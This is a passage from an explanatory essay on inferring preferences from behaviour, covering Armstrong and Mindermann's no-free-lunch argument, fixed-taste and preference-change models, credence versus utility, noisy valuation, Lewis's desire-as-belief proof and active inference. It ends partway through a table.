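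The pair we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify what the customer does, which of her choices are mistakes, and how serious those mistakes are. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the experiment with social security numbers, a reasonable description of the students would have to specify exactly how far an irrelevant number moved each student's price for each product. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and from day to day in the same person, so a list of the customer's actions is unlikely to imply a particular set of judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

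The shortest program for the customer's behaviour may itself contain her motives and a process for acting on them, because that is how her brain produces the behaviour. If so, anyone who found that program would have found the reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would only be longer ways of writing it. This is a good objection to the conjecture if the program divides into a reward and a planner, but nobody knows whether it does.

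It doesn't solve the problem of reversed rewards. To turn the tea lover into the coffee lover, we reverse the sign of every reward and swap "highest" with "lowest" in the planner. Programs to find the highest and the lowest number are about equally long, so simplicity gives no good reason to choose one description over the other. (The result does depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the tea lover, but then he would have put the answer in himself.)

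People nevertheless make judgements like this all the time, and often agree. If the customer complains every evening that she shouldn't have had the coffee, most of us would conclude that the coffee was a mistake. But complaining is also behaviour, and the coffee lover's planner could produce the same complaints. We set that possibility aside because we assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some they did not learn from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

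All the pairs in the table predict the same orders, so the café owner has no reason to choose between them. In a later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes predicting what people will do from finding out what they want in order to satisfy it. The friend has the second task, which is harder, especially if he doesn't know the customer's beliefs, since she may order coffee only because she thinks it will keep her awake.

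### Restrictions that give a description content

An observer can make any of these descriptions informative by saying in advance what would count against it. If the description involves several motives, he can fix their number and the rule that combines them. Suppose a diner ranks desserts by what she thinks she should eat, and separately by what she wants. She rules out the dessert on the menu that comes last in the first ranking, then takes the one she wants most from the rest.

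| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she should eat | Fruit | Yoghurt | Cake |
| What she wants | Cake | Yoghurt | Fruit |

Offered fruit or yoghurt, a diner rules out the yoghurt and eats the fruit. If cake is also on the menu, she rules out the cake and eats the yoghurt. Adding a dessert that she never eats has changed her choice. Even if we don't know her rankings, this rule can produce only 12 of the 24 possible choice functions for three desserts. The description would be wrong if her choices between pairs of desserts formed a cycle, or if she was offered all three and took one that loses to both of the others.

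Economists have proposed many rules of this sort. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Reason-based choice*, treat a decision as a bargain between selves and use one bargaining rule to explain both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, which is more convincing than a new motive for each. De Clippel and Rozen (2024), in *Bounded Rationality in Choice Theory*, survey five main ways of modelling departures from standard rational choice, along with experimental tests.

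An observer can also learn more by changing one motive while leaving the others alone. Suppose he thinks the café customer orders coffee after a bad night to stay alert. One morning the café tells her it has only decaf. If he is right, she should order tea. If she orders coffee out of habit, she will probably have the decaf. She might avoid decaf because she dislikes the taste, so on another morning he could offer her a caffeine tablet before she orders. If she switches to tea both times, her orders are hard to explain without a wish to be alert.

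Evidence about how she decides can separate descriptions that fit the same choices. The table's indifferent planner doesn't use a reward, so that description gives no reason to expect her to take longer over some orders than others. If she weighs her wish to be alert against her liking for tea, she should be slowest when the two are closely matched, perhaps after a night of mediocre sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this evidence, because a policy lists only what an agent does. But how long she takes would not distinguish the tea lover from the coffee lover, since both compare the same drinks. To tell them apart, the observer still needs an assumption, such as that people usually choose better when they are rested.

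New choices are a good test of a description because nobody can adjust it to fit them in advance. A waiter can use the rule "He orders the second-cheapest wine" to predict what the diner will order from a new wine list. The two orderings of four wines don't help predict whether he would choose a fifth wine. They don't even predict his choice between the $10 and $30 wines, because each ordering favours a different one and the waiter can't tell which ordering applies until the diner chooses.

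## Explaining changed choices by beliefs instead of preferences

Another way to restrict a description is to assume that the agent's wants stay the same and explain her changed choices by changes in her beliefs. If the café customer switches to tea after reading that coffee is ruining her sleep, she may still want sleep, alertness and a pleasant taste as much as before. Her preference between the drinks then depends on what she thinks each will do for her.

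### Tastes that never change

The boldest version of this approach is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), or "there is no disputing about tastes". Stigler and Becker did not use the saying in its usual sense, to end an argument that has come down to a difference in taste. They meant that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who explains new behaviour by new tastes has given up too early, and should keep looking for differences in prices or incomes. They admitted that they could not prove this directly, and asked readers to judge the approach by how much it explains.

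Stigler and Becker assume that households want things like prestige, health and the enjoyment of music, and produce them from goods, time, skill and knowledge. They use this assumption to answer John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that advertising creates new wants. Suppose a household wants prestige and believes that a $100 necklace provides 2 units of it, at $50 a unit. Fashionable clothes provide prestige at $40 a unit, so the household buys clothes. After an advertising campaign, it believes that the necklace provides 4 units. Prestige from necklaces now costs $25 a unit, so the household switches to necklaces, although it wants prestige no more than before. The explanation works whether or not the advertisements were true. It can also be tested, because it implies that the household will go back to clothes if it learns that necklaces provide no prestige.

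Habits can have a similar explanation. Suppose a shopper buys a $5 bag of coffee every week. Comparing shops costs her $2.50 in time, and after each comparison the price at the shop she chose rises by 1% a week relative to the best price elsewhere. In Stigler and Becker's model, the cheapest policy is to compare shops once every r purchases, where C is the cost of comparing, p is the price and d is the rate at which the price rises:

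r = √(2C/(dp)) = √(5/0.05) = 10

For most of those ten weeks, a cheaper shop is available, but she stays with hers because she doesn't find it worthwhile to look for a better one. An observer might mistake this for loyalty.

Some of their other explanations rely less on beliefs. They say that someone who hears a lot of good music often wants to hear more because she has become better at appreciating it, so she gets more from each hour of listening. They say that a heroin user wants euphoria, and that each dose increases the amount of heroin he will need to produce it later. If his demand for euphoria hardly falls as the amount needed rises, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. This explanation is harder to accept because heroin acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it didn't affect whatever makes people want things. It is also not clearly simpler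 to assume a fixed demand for something nobody can observe, which responds in just the right way to the amount of heroin needed, than to assume that the drug changes what its users want.

### Changes that are not new information

In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. They also mention a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. They find it unsatisfactory to say that these people only learned some facts.

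In their model, options have many features, but only some of these motivate the agent at a given time. The utility of an option is the sum of its values on the features that currently motivate him. Suppose only income motivates the businessman before the crash, while income and service to others both motivate him afterwards:

| | Value of its income | Value of its service to others | Utility before the crash | Utility after the crash |
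|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Charity work | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

He always knew that charities help people, but this did not affect his choice before the crash. Similarly, Bob hardly thought about being a good family member until he visited home. A feature can also stop motivating someone. In Dietrich and List's example, a poor person becomes rich and stops caring about poverty, although he still knows everything he used to know about it.

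The model rules out some changes in how the businessman ranks jobs. If two business jobs do equally little for others, he must rank them in the same order after the crash as before. With three features, eight different sets of features might motivate him. Without restrictions, each set could come with an unrelated ranking, but in the model three lists of values, one for each feature, determine all eight rankings.

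A defender of fixed tastes might say that the crash taught the businessman something, perhaps how short life is. We can test such claims by asking whether the person could have predicted the change. Suppose a woman of thirty values a loud concert at $60, and thinks that experience is equally likely to raise this to $80 or lower it to $40. Her expected future valuation is $60, which matches her current one, as it should. If she were sure that experience would teach her to value a concert at only $20, she should value it at $20 already. So if people can foresee which way their preferences will move, as they can with many effects of ageing, they are not just learning. Stigler and Becker could still say that her tastes will stay the same but a concert will take more effort at seventy, because she will tire sooner. But the test also counts against explaining temptation by beliefs. Someone who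 knows on Monday that she will order dessert on Friday and regret it on Saturday does not expect to learn anything about desserts in between.

Economists and philosophers can explain changed choices by combining beliefs and preferences. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three models. In the first, only new information changes preferences. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can fundamental desires. The third model can represent any change that the others can, so its better fit is not evidence for it. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues) points out that preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light. For example, someone who first learns that decaf exists has no earlier beliefs about it to revise.

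Assuming that tastes are fixed is a useful habit, even though it is implausible that everyone's tastes are fixed. An observer who can explain any surprising choice by a new taste has no reason to find out what the agent believes.

### The same bets from different beliefs

To explain a choice by beliefs, an observer has to separate what the agent believes from what she wants, and her choices may not give him enough information to do so. Suppose a football fan will risk up to $20 to win $10 if her team wins. She may think the team has a 2/3 chance, so that her expected gain, 2/3 × $10, equals her expected loss, 1/3 × $20. Or she may think the team has only a 1/2 chance, but value a dollar twice as much after a win because she would spend it celebrating. Her expected gain is then 1/2 × 10 × 2, which again equals her expected loss, 1/2 × 20.

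More generally, let p be her credence that the team will win, and let m be the value of a dollar after a win compared with its value otherwise. For small sums, she will risk L dollars to win W dollars if:

p × m × W > (1 − p) × L

Her bets therefore reveal only the combination pm/(1 − p), which is 2 in every row here:

| Credence in a win (p) | Value of a dollar after a win (m) | pm/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
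| 1/3 | Four times as much | 2 |
| 1/2 | Twice as much | 2 |
| 2/3 | The same | 2 |
| 4/5 | Half as much | 2 |

Economists usually assume that money is worth the same whatever happens, which implies that her credence is 2/3. This assumption is often reasonable, but her bets do not show that it is true.

We can't find out which row describes her by offering more bets. We could let her choose between $10 if the team wins and $10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and vary the share of red balls until she is indifferent. That share is two thirds in every row, because a dollar won on the urn is also worth more to her if the team wins. If an injury to the striker halves the odds she gives her team, the most she will risk to win $10 falls to $10 in every row. Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't help either, because the payment is another bet.

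*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on LessWrong, reports a more general point by Vladimir Nesov. If credences and utilities represent someone's preferences, then two probability functions can represent them as well, and we can mix the two until neither is recognisably her beliefs. To see how, consider two other fans:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's credence | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
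| Ann's utility | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Beth's credence | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Beth's utility | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Credence × utility, for both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 1, so it has the form of a probability function. Beth's credences are halfway between Ann's and this row. Suppose each fan values a piece of news at the average utility of the results it leaves open. Hearing that the team did not lose is then worth 1 ÷ 3/4 = 1.33 to Ann and 1 ÷ 7/8 = 1.14 to Beth. Despite such differences, they rank all possible news about the result in the same order. Both would most like to hear that the team won, then that it did not lose, then that it drew, then that it did not win, and finally that it lost. So we can't tell from their preferences about news that Beth is more optimistic.

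The post raises this because people think beliefs can be right or wrong, and values much less so. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI system that would work out what humanity would want if its false beliefs were corrected, but would treat humanity's values with more respect. Such a system needs to tell beliefs from values. A friend of the first fan needs to do the same if he is sure that her team has an even chance of winning. If she believes the chance is 2/3, he should try to change her mind before she loses money. If she agrees with him and just enjoys money more after a win, she has made no mistake.

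He could ask her what she thinks the team's chances are, with nothing at stake, and assume that she answers honestly. He could also offer bets on something that she values equally after a win and a loss, perhaps a donation to a distant charity. She will still risk twice what she could win if she gives the team a 2/3 chance, but will now risk no more than she could win if she gives it an even chance. Or he could wait until after the match, when her credence no longer matters, and see how long she would work for $20. She should work longer after a win if money is then worth more to her. But if a win also doubled the value of an hour's rest, she would work equally long either way. The comparison therefore requires something that she values equally after a win and a loss. This is a mild assumption in practice, since few people would value everything twice as much because of a football result.

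### Estimates pulled towards what one expects

An agent may also be uncertain how much an option is worth to her. Suppose someone judges a bottle of wine by its label. Her impression of its value contains random error, so she should combine it with what she knows about wines in general. If the errors and the values of wines both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

Estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × average wine, where w = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

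Here σ measures how much wines differ in value, and ν measures the error in her impression. The more error, the more her estimate shrinks towards the average. Suppose wines are worth $20 to her on average, with σ = $10, and this bottle is really worth $40 to her:

| How she judges the bottle | ν | w | Her estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | $5 | 0.8 | $36 |
| At a glance | $10 | 0.5 | $30 |
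| While talking to a friend | $20 | 0.2 | $24 |

She would now pay a different amount for the bottle, even though its worth to her has not changed. Her choices can change too. Suppose another bottle, which she knows well (ν = $5), is really worth $30 to her. She values it at 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = $28 on average. She will usually choose the unfamiliar bottle if she examines it carefully, and the familiar one if she is distracted. Unlike the disturbances in a random utility model, these errors arise before she values the options and bias her estimates in a predictable direction.

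*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) uses this idea to explain why people turn down small bets with favourable odds. Economists' usual explanation for caution, that each extra dollar is worth less to people than the last, fits small bets poorly because a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if the value of extra dollars fell fast enough to make someone refuse small bets, she would also refuse extremely favourable large ones.

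Khaw and colleagues start from how people judge the number of dots in a cloud without counting. People overestimate small clouds of more than about five dots and underestimate large ones, and how well they can tell two clouds apart depends on the ratio of the dot counts, not the difference. This suggests that the brain represents numbers on a logarithmic scale with random error. Khaw and colleagues propose that people often judge sums of money in the same way, even when they read them as numerals.

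Suppose someone chooses between C dollars for certain and a chance p of winning X dollars. She wants as much money as possible on average and has no dislike of risk. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X is more than her estimate of C. Because her estimates shrink on the logarithmic scale, a ratio of X/C looks to her, on average, like (X/C)^β, where β is the weight w applied to logarithms. She therefore takes the gamble half the time when:

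X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

With no error, β is 1, and a gamble with an even chance of winning must pay $20 to match a certain $10. If β is 0.8, the gamble must pay about $23.80, so she will usually turn down an even chance of $22, although it is worth $11 on average. Her caution does not disappear when the sums are small, since the prize must still be about $2.38 to match a certain $1.

Khaw and colleagues found that people whose choices were more random were also more averse to small risks, as the model predicts. In a replication, Garcia and colleagues found that both tendencies correlated with a separate measure of how imprecisely people represented numbers. Other experimenters have made people look more averse to risk by giving them a second task at the same time. We wouldn't expect any of this if the caution were just a preference. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*,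 Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) also use noise to explain why the size of the stakes should matter more when people price lotteries than when they choose between them.

"Belief" has an unusual meaning here. The participants can repeat the amounts exactly, and Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to take $20 over $22. The imprecise estimate guides a quick judgement, and it may conflict with what the person would say if asked. If the estimate counts as a belief, people can have two beliefs about the same sum of money.

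### Doubting one's own valuation

People often know that their valuations are rough. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) reports experiments with over 3,000 people. After valuing a lottery, participants stated how certain they were that its true value to them was within a dollar-wide range around their answer. They expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their valuations.

The doubt predicted a well-known pattern in how people treat probabilities. Suppose someone shrinks every probability towards 50%, giving the stated figure a weight of 0.6. She treats a 10% chance as 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26%, and a 90% chance as 74%. If she otherwise values gambles by their average payout, she will pay $26 for a 10% chance of $100, which makes her look fond of risk, but only $74 for a 90% chance, which makes her look averse to it. The pattern reverses for losses, since she would pay $26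 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $100 but only $74 to avoid a 90% chance. Enke and Graeber cite the example of Barack Obama, who called the odds a coin toss when intelligence officers gave him estimates between 30% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan.

The more uncertain people were, the more they shrank probabilities. Among valuations people had no doubt about, the median showed essentially no shrinking. When Enke and Graeber made the lotteries harder to work out, for example by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions, people became more uncertain and less responsive to the odds, which a fixed taste for long shots would not explain. Enke and Graeber leave open whether the shrinking comes from errors or from people's awareness of their errors.

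Their question assumes that the lottery has a true value to the person. Someone who is 60% certain of her answer may have a definite value that she finds hard to work out, or she may have no definite value, as Slovic would suggest, and be expressing that. The experiments show that her doubt is informative, but not which of these it reflects.

Ryan Oprea removed the risk. He represented a lottery as 100 boxes containing money, one of which would be opened at random to determine the payment. A "mirror" of the lottery used the same boxes but paid the average of their contents for certain. If ten boxes hold $20 each and the rest are empty, the mirror pays $2. Oprea found that people misjudged mirrors in the same way as lotteries, paying too much when few boxes contained money and too little when most did. Enke and Graeber note that these errors also correlated with cognitive uncertainty.

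In many experiments on unstable preferences, nobody can say which of a person's conflicting answers is the mistake. The mirrors avoid this problem because anyone who wants more money should value this mirror at $2, so a price of $5 is an error. If people make the same error with the lottery, their prices for it may not reflect a taste for risk either.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in a 2025 comment that most of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Participants who made no mistakes priced the mirrors much more accurately but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. The others may have priced mirrors and lotteries alike because they thought the mirrors were lotteries. A defender of Oprea can reply that people who pass such checks probably also find the valuations easiest, so leaving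 out everyone else removes the errors he wanted to study. Both points are reasonable, and we cannot tell from the mirrors alone how much of the pattern comes from error. The evidence from making lotteries harder does not depend on participants understanding the mirrors.

### Learning from how the options are presented

Some shifts in choice that look irrational may be sensible responses to information. A diner who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter may think the cafeteria puts its best dishes there. In 2006, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie had people pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one and then hand over the "half-empty" cup. They tended to choose the cup that had been full. So someone who hears a cup called "half empty" can reasonably guess that it used to be fuller, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

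The compromise effect may have a similar explanation. Birger Wernerfelt suggested in 1995 that buyers often know how their needs compare with other people's but not which product meets them. Someone who thinks she is a typical photographer has little basis for choosing between cameras priced at $170 and $240. If the shop also stocks one at $470, she may infer that typical photographers buy the one at $240. Her needs are the same, but she has learned something about which camera suits them.

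We can test this explanation by telling buyers that someone picked the cameras at random. If the explanation is right and buyers believe what they are told, they should no longer infer anything from the range, and the effect should disappear. In decision field theory, the effect comes from comparing the cameras, so it should remain. Experimenters can also ask people what they believe about the options. If a new context changes what people choose but not what they think of the products, they are probably not responding to information about the products. The explanation also has trouble with random anchors, since the last digits of a social security number give no information about the value of a keyboard.

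People can also care about the context of a choice for its own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna, a dinner guest, declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. The orange gives her no information about the apple, but it lets her take the apple without being rude. To predict her choice, an observer needs to know that she wants to be polite.

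### Inferring one's own values from one's behaviour

People can also be wrong or uncertain about what they themselves value. "Identity, Morals, and Taboos", a 2011 paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, models this. A person knows how much she cares about something when she acts, but later she may remember what she did and not how she felt. She then has to infer her values from her actions, as a stranger would. When she acts, she takes into account what she will later conclude.

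Suppose she is deciding whether to give to charity. She may be generous or not, and she would like to believe later that she is:

| | If she is generous | If she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from giving | 12 | 4 |
| Benefit of later believing that she is generous | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of giving | −15 | −15 |
| Total | 7 | −1 |

If only generous people give, someone who remembers giving can conclude that she is generous. Being able to draw this conclusion later makes giving worthwhile for a generous person but not for anyone else, so the conclusion is correct. A generous person who kept a reliable diary of her feelings would not give, because the satisfaction alone is worth less than the cost. Whether she gives therefore depends on what she expects to remember, even if her values stay the same.

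Incentives affect what a donor can infer about herself from giving. Suppose generous and ungenerous people are equally common, and the charity gives each donor a present worth 3. If a quarter of the ungenerous people now give, a donor is generous with probability 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%. Believing this is worth 8 to her, so an ungenerous person gets 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 from giving, exactly what it costs. More people give, but generous donors are less sure they are generous than they would be without the present. In a 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole showed that rewards can even reduce giving by making it weaker evidence of good motives.

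In 2004 they applied a similar model to self-control. Someone unsure how strong her will is treats a lapse as evidence of weakness, and so has less reason to resist next time. This gives a more precise version of Ainslie's idea that people treat each choice as a precedent, and explains why a small indulgence could matter to someone who would otherwise not care about it.

An observer might describe the donor more simply, as someone who gets 22 units of satisfaction from giving. Both descriptions fit her donation, but only Bénabou and Tirole's predicts that she will give less if giving would reveal nothing new about her. Their model still explains her behaviour partly by a preference, because she wants to hold a particular belief about herself.

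Ayelet Gneezy, Uri Gneezy and colleagues reported field experiments in 2012 that are consistent with such a want. Fewer people bought a product when they could name their own price than when it had a low fixed price. Anyone willing to pay the fixed price could have named that price or a lower one, so a preference for the product over the money can't explain why they didn't buy it. The researchers concluded that people felt bad about paying less than seemed appropriate, and preferred to go without.

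## Whether wanting something can be a kind of belief

The shopper who switches from clothes to necklaces has a belief about necklaces and a separate desire for prestige. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have asked whether the desire could also be a belief. Wanting tea might just be believing that tea would be good, or predicting that one will drink it. If so, someone torn between two motives would be unsure what would be good or what she will do, and evidence could help her decide.

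### Belief and desire as separate states

The opposing view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Sinhababu states it as two claims in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. The first is that to act, a person needs a desire, a belief about how to satisfy it, and nothing else. The second is that reasoning can change her desires only if it starts from a desire she already has. For example, learning that coffee is ruining her sleep gives the café customer a reason to want tea only because she already wants to sleep.

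David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) defends the view that beliefs can't move people to act without desires. His opponent describes a philosophy department's hiring decision. Neiss is your old friend, and is affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that people can be moved by cold desires, like your wish to hire the best candidate, as well as by warm ones, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague.

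This reply is hard to test, because we could posit a cold desire behind any action that seems to come from belief alone. It also suggests a compromise. Perhaps your cold desire for Meane to get the job is the same thing as your belief that it would be good.

### Lewis's argument against the identity

Suppose we measure the strength of desires on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, the strength of a rational person's desire for something always equals her credence that it would be good. If you are 90% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you want it with strength 0.9.

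Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that the thesis that wanting something is believing it to be good applies only to rational people, because most of us often want things we know won't satisfy us. "Good" could mean that the thing would satisfy the person's own considered desires, rather than that it is objectively good, so a follower of Hume might accept the thesis too.

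Lewis published a complicated proof against the thesis in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996. The simpler proof has four steps, where A is any proposition:

1. A rational person's desire for A equals her credence that A is good, whatever she has learned so far.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how strongly she desires A, a condition called invariance.
3. Her credence that A is good must therefore equal her credence that A is good given that A is true. Otherwise, learning A would change the credence and, by step 1, the desire.
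4. Some evidence makes these two credences unequal, so a person who responds properly to evidence can't always satisfy both of the first two steps.

To see how step 4 works, suppose you haven't heard how the vote went. You think it equally likely that Meane did or didn't get the job, and equally likely that this would or wouldn't be good, which gives four equally likely cases. A colleague who knows the result, and whose judgement you trust, tells you, "Either Meane got the job, or it would have been good." This rules out the case in which Meane didn't get the job and it wouldn't have been good. The last column shows what would happen if she had instead said that the two were not both true.

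| | Before | After "Meane got it or it would be good" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane got it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Meane got it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Credence that it would be good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, given that Meane got it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

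After the colleague's first remark, your desire for Meane to get the job should have strength 2/3. If you then learn that Meane did get it, your credence that this is good falls to 1/2, so your desire has to fall too, which violates invariance.

Weakening the thesis so that desire only has to be close to the credence, or proportional to it, doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap between the two can be large and can go either way, so the proof still works. They call someone who clings to the thesis "epistemically paralysed", since she could keep to it only by refusing to change her mind in the normal way.

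Lewis defended invariance by imagining possibilities described so completely that the description includes what is good. In one, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer forever. Lewis says this would be good, because the description stipulates it, though he gives the possibility almost no credence. Evidence can change how likely such a possibility is, but not how good it is.

### Which step to give up

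Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reject its assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. On some theories of ethics, it means something like "I approve of A", which is a different claim for each speaker. When your credences change, the proposition you express by "It would be good for Meane to get the job" may change too. Your credence in the new proposition could then match your new desire.

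Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. However strongly someone desires A, we can almost always find some proposition they believe to the same degree, but that gives us no reason to call it the proposition that A is good. The reply also makes disagreement hard to explain. If I say that hiring Meane was good and you deny it, we would only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can still treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

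They have a stronger case with "right" than with "good". Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the best expected results from the agent's own point of view, so what is right for her depends on her credences. But the version about approval does little for someone who hopes to replace wants with beliefs. If approving of A involves wanting A, then the belief that I approve of A is a belief about a want, and the want has not been replaced.

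Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to step 4. They separate facts, such as who got the job, from values, such as whether that would be good, and assume that a person's credences about the two are independent. If factual news raises your credence that Meane got the job from 50% to 90%, the four cases in the table go from 1/4 each to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Your credence that it would be good stays at 1/2, both overall and given that Meane got the job. The colleague's remarks cause trouble because they mix facts with values.

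The drawback is that factual news can never change such a person's mind about values. A respected colleague's praise for Meane is a fact, and most of us would treat it as some evidence that hiring Meane would be good. When facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List think we should give up invariance rather than treat the two as independent. Suppose a poor sprinter who is good at the high jump hopes that high-jumping is what makes a great athlete. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres, she might hope the opposite.

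Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance altogether. They follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who measured how desirable something is by how welcome the news of it would be. Suppose you have an even chance of getting a job, and the news that you got it would be worth 10 to you and the news that you didn't would be worth −10. If your chance rises to 90%, the good news is worth only 2 and the bad news −18. The difference is still 20 and the probability-weighted average is still zero (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0), but the good news is worth less because you already expected it. Once you are certain of the job, the news that you got it is worth nothing. So on this measure, learning that A is true almost always changes how desirable A is.

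Bradley and Stefánsson are right about Jeffrey's measure, but we could choose another. If every complete possibility keeps a fixed value, and the value of A is the average over the possibilities in which A is true, then learning A doesn't change that average, so invariance holds. Jeffrey's measure also makes the thesis that wanting is a kind of belief less natural. If you at first thought it good that Meane got the job, you would have to become less sure that it was good as you became surer that it had happened. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, and say that only the numbers change, not the ranking of possibilities.

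In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek offer two other ways to defend the thesis. Someone who accepts it could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause rather than by what they are evidence for. Or she could say that Lewis has refuted the thesis only for extremely idealised agents. An ordinary person's credences are probably too rough to match her desires exactly anyway.

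### How good, as well as how likely to be good

Bradley and Stefánsson also object to the thesis on grounds that don't rely on invariance. Suppose two friends fall out of your boat. You are 90% sure that it would be good to save the first, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save one. The thesis then requires you to be 180% sure that saving both would be good. With six friends in the water, you could be at most 1/6 sure that it would be good to save any particular one.

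This objection is simpler than Lewis's and, i​n practice, more damaging. A credence measures how sure someone is that a thing is good, and she may be equally sure about a biscuit and a rescue. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person instead desires something as much as she expects good from it:

Desire for A = sum over all levels of goodness of (level × credence in that level, given A)

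If each friend's survival adds 1 unit of good, then saving one friend for certain is worth 1 unit. An even chance of saving both or neither is also worth 1 unit (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0), and saving both for certain is worth 2.

This formula is expected utility with "goodness" in place of "utility", which is why Broome thinks both sides should accept it. A follower of Hume can say that people's desires ultimately determine how good each outcome is, and an opponent can deny it. The formula therefore fits both the view that wants are beliefs and the opposite view. It may also be vulnerable to an argument like Lewis's. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that only trivial cases satisfy both Broome's thesis and three other conditions he considers reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson keep a version of the thesis by letting the content of "the outcome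 is good to degree 2" change with the person's desires, much as Hájek and Pettit do with "good".

None of these versions describes people with competing motives very well. After a bad night, the café customer may believe that coffee would be better for her, and her desire then follows her belief. But the diner who decides on Monday to skip Friday's dessert may eat it on Friday even though she thinks that eating it is bad. A desire-as-belief theorist can call her irrational, but still needs something other than her belief about what is good to explain why she eats it.

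### Preferences as predictions

Neuroscientists have proposed a different way to turn wants into beliefs. In active inference, a theory developed by Karl Friston and others, an agent perceives by adjusting its predictions to match what it observes, and acts to make its observations match its predictions. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, explain that the theory tries to replace rewards with a preference distribution, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Outcomes with a high probability are the agent's goals. The relevant belief is therefore about whether an outcome will happen, not whether it would be good.

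The agent compares policies, which here are sequences of actions, by their expected free energy. Lower is better:

Expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − learning about observations − learning about actions

- Risk is how far the outcomes that the agent predicts under a policy differ from its preference distribution.
- Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. It is high if, for example, the same coffee tastes strong in one cup and weak in the next.
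- Learning about observations is how much the agent expects to find out about what it observes in each state.
- Learning about actions is how much it expects to find out about what its actions do.

If q is the probability that the agent predicts for an outcome under a policy, and p is the outcome's probability in the preference distribution, then:

Risk = sum over outcomes of q × ln(q/p)

Suppose the café customer's preference distribution gives 0.88 to being alert all morning and 0.12 to being drowsy. She knows what each drink does and can tell how she feels, so only risk matters. A drink certain to keep her alert has a risk of −ln 0.88 = 0.13, and one certain to make her drowsy has a risk of −ln 0.12 = 2.12. The difference is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

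These numbers work like utilities. In active inference, the probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−expected free energy), if the agent has no other evidence about which policy it is following. The agent therefore chooses the first of these two drinks with a probability of 88%. The logit formula with s = 1 gives the same probability for a customer who values the first drink 2 units more than the second. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) accordingly treats expected free energy as the negative of a value function, the measure of long-run reward that computer scientists use to train agents. It also proposes a way to learn a preference distribution from the behaviour of experts.

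The match with utility breaks down when outcomes are uncertain. The table compares four drinks, using a utility of 2 for being alert and 0 for being drowsy:

| Chance that the drink keeps her alert | Risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 88% | 0 | 1.76 |
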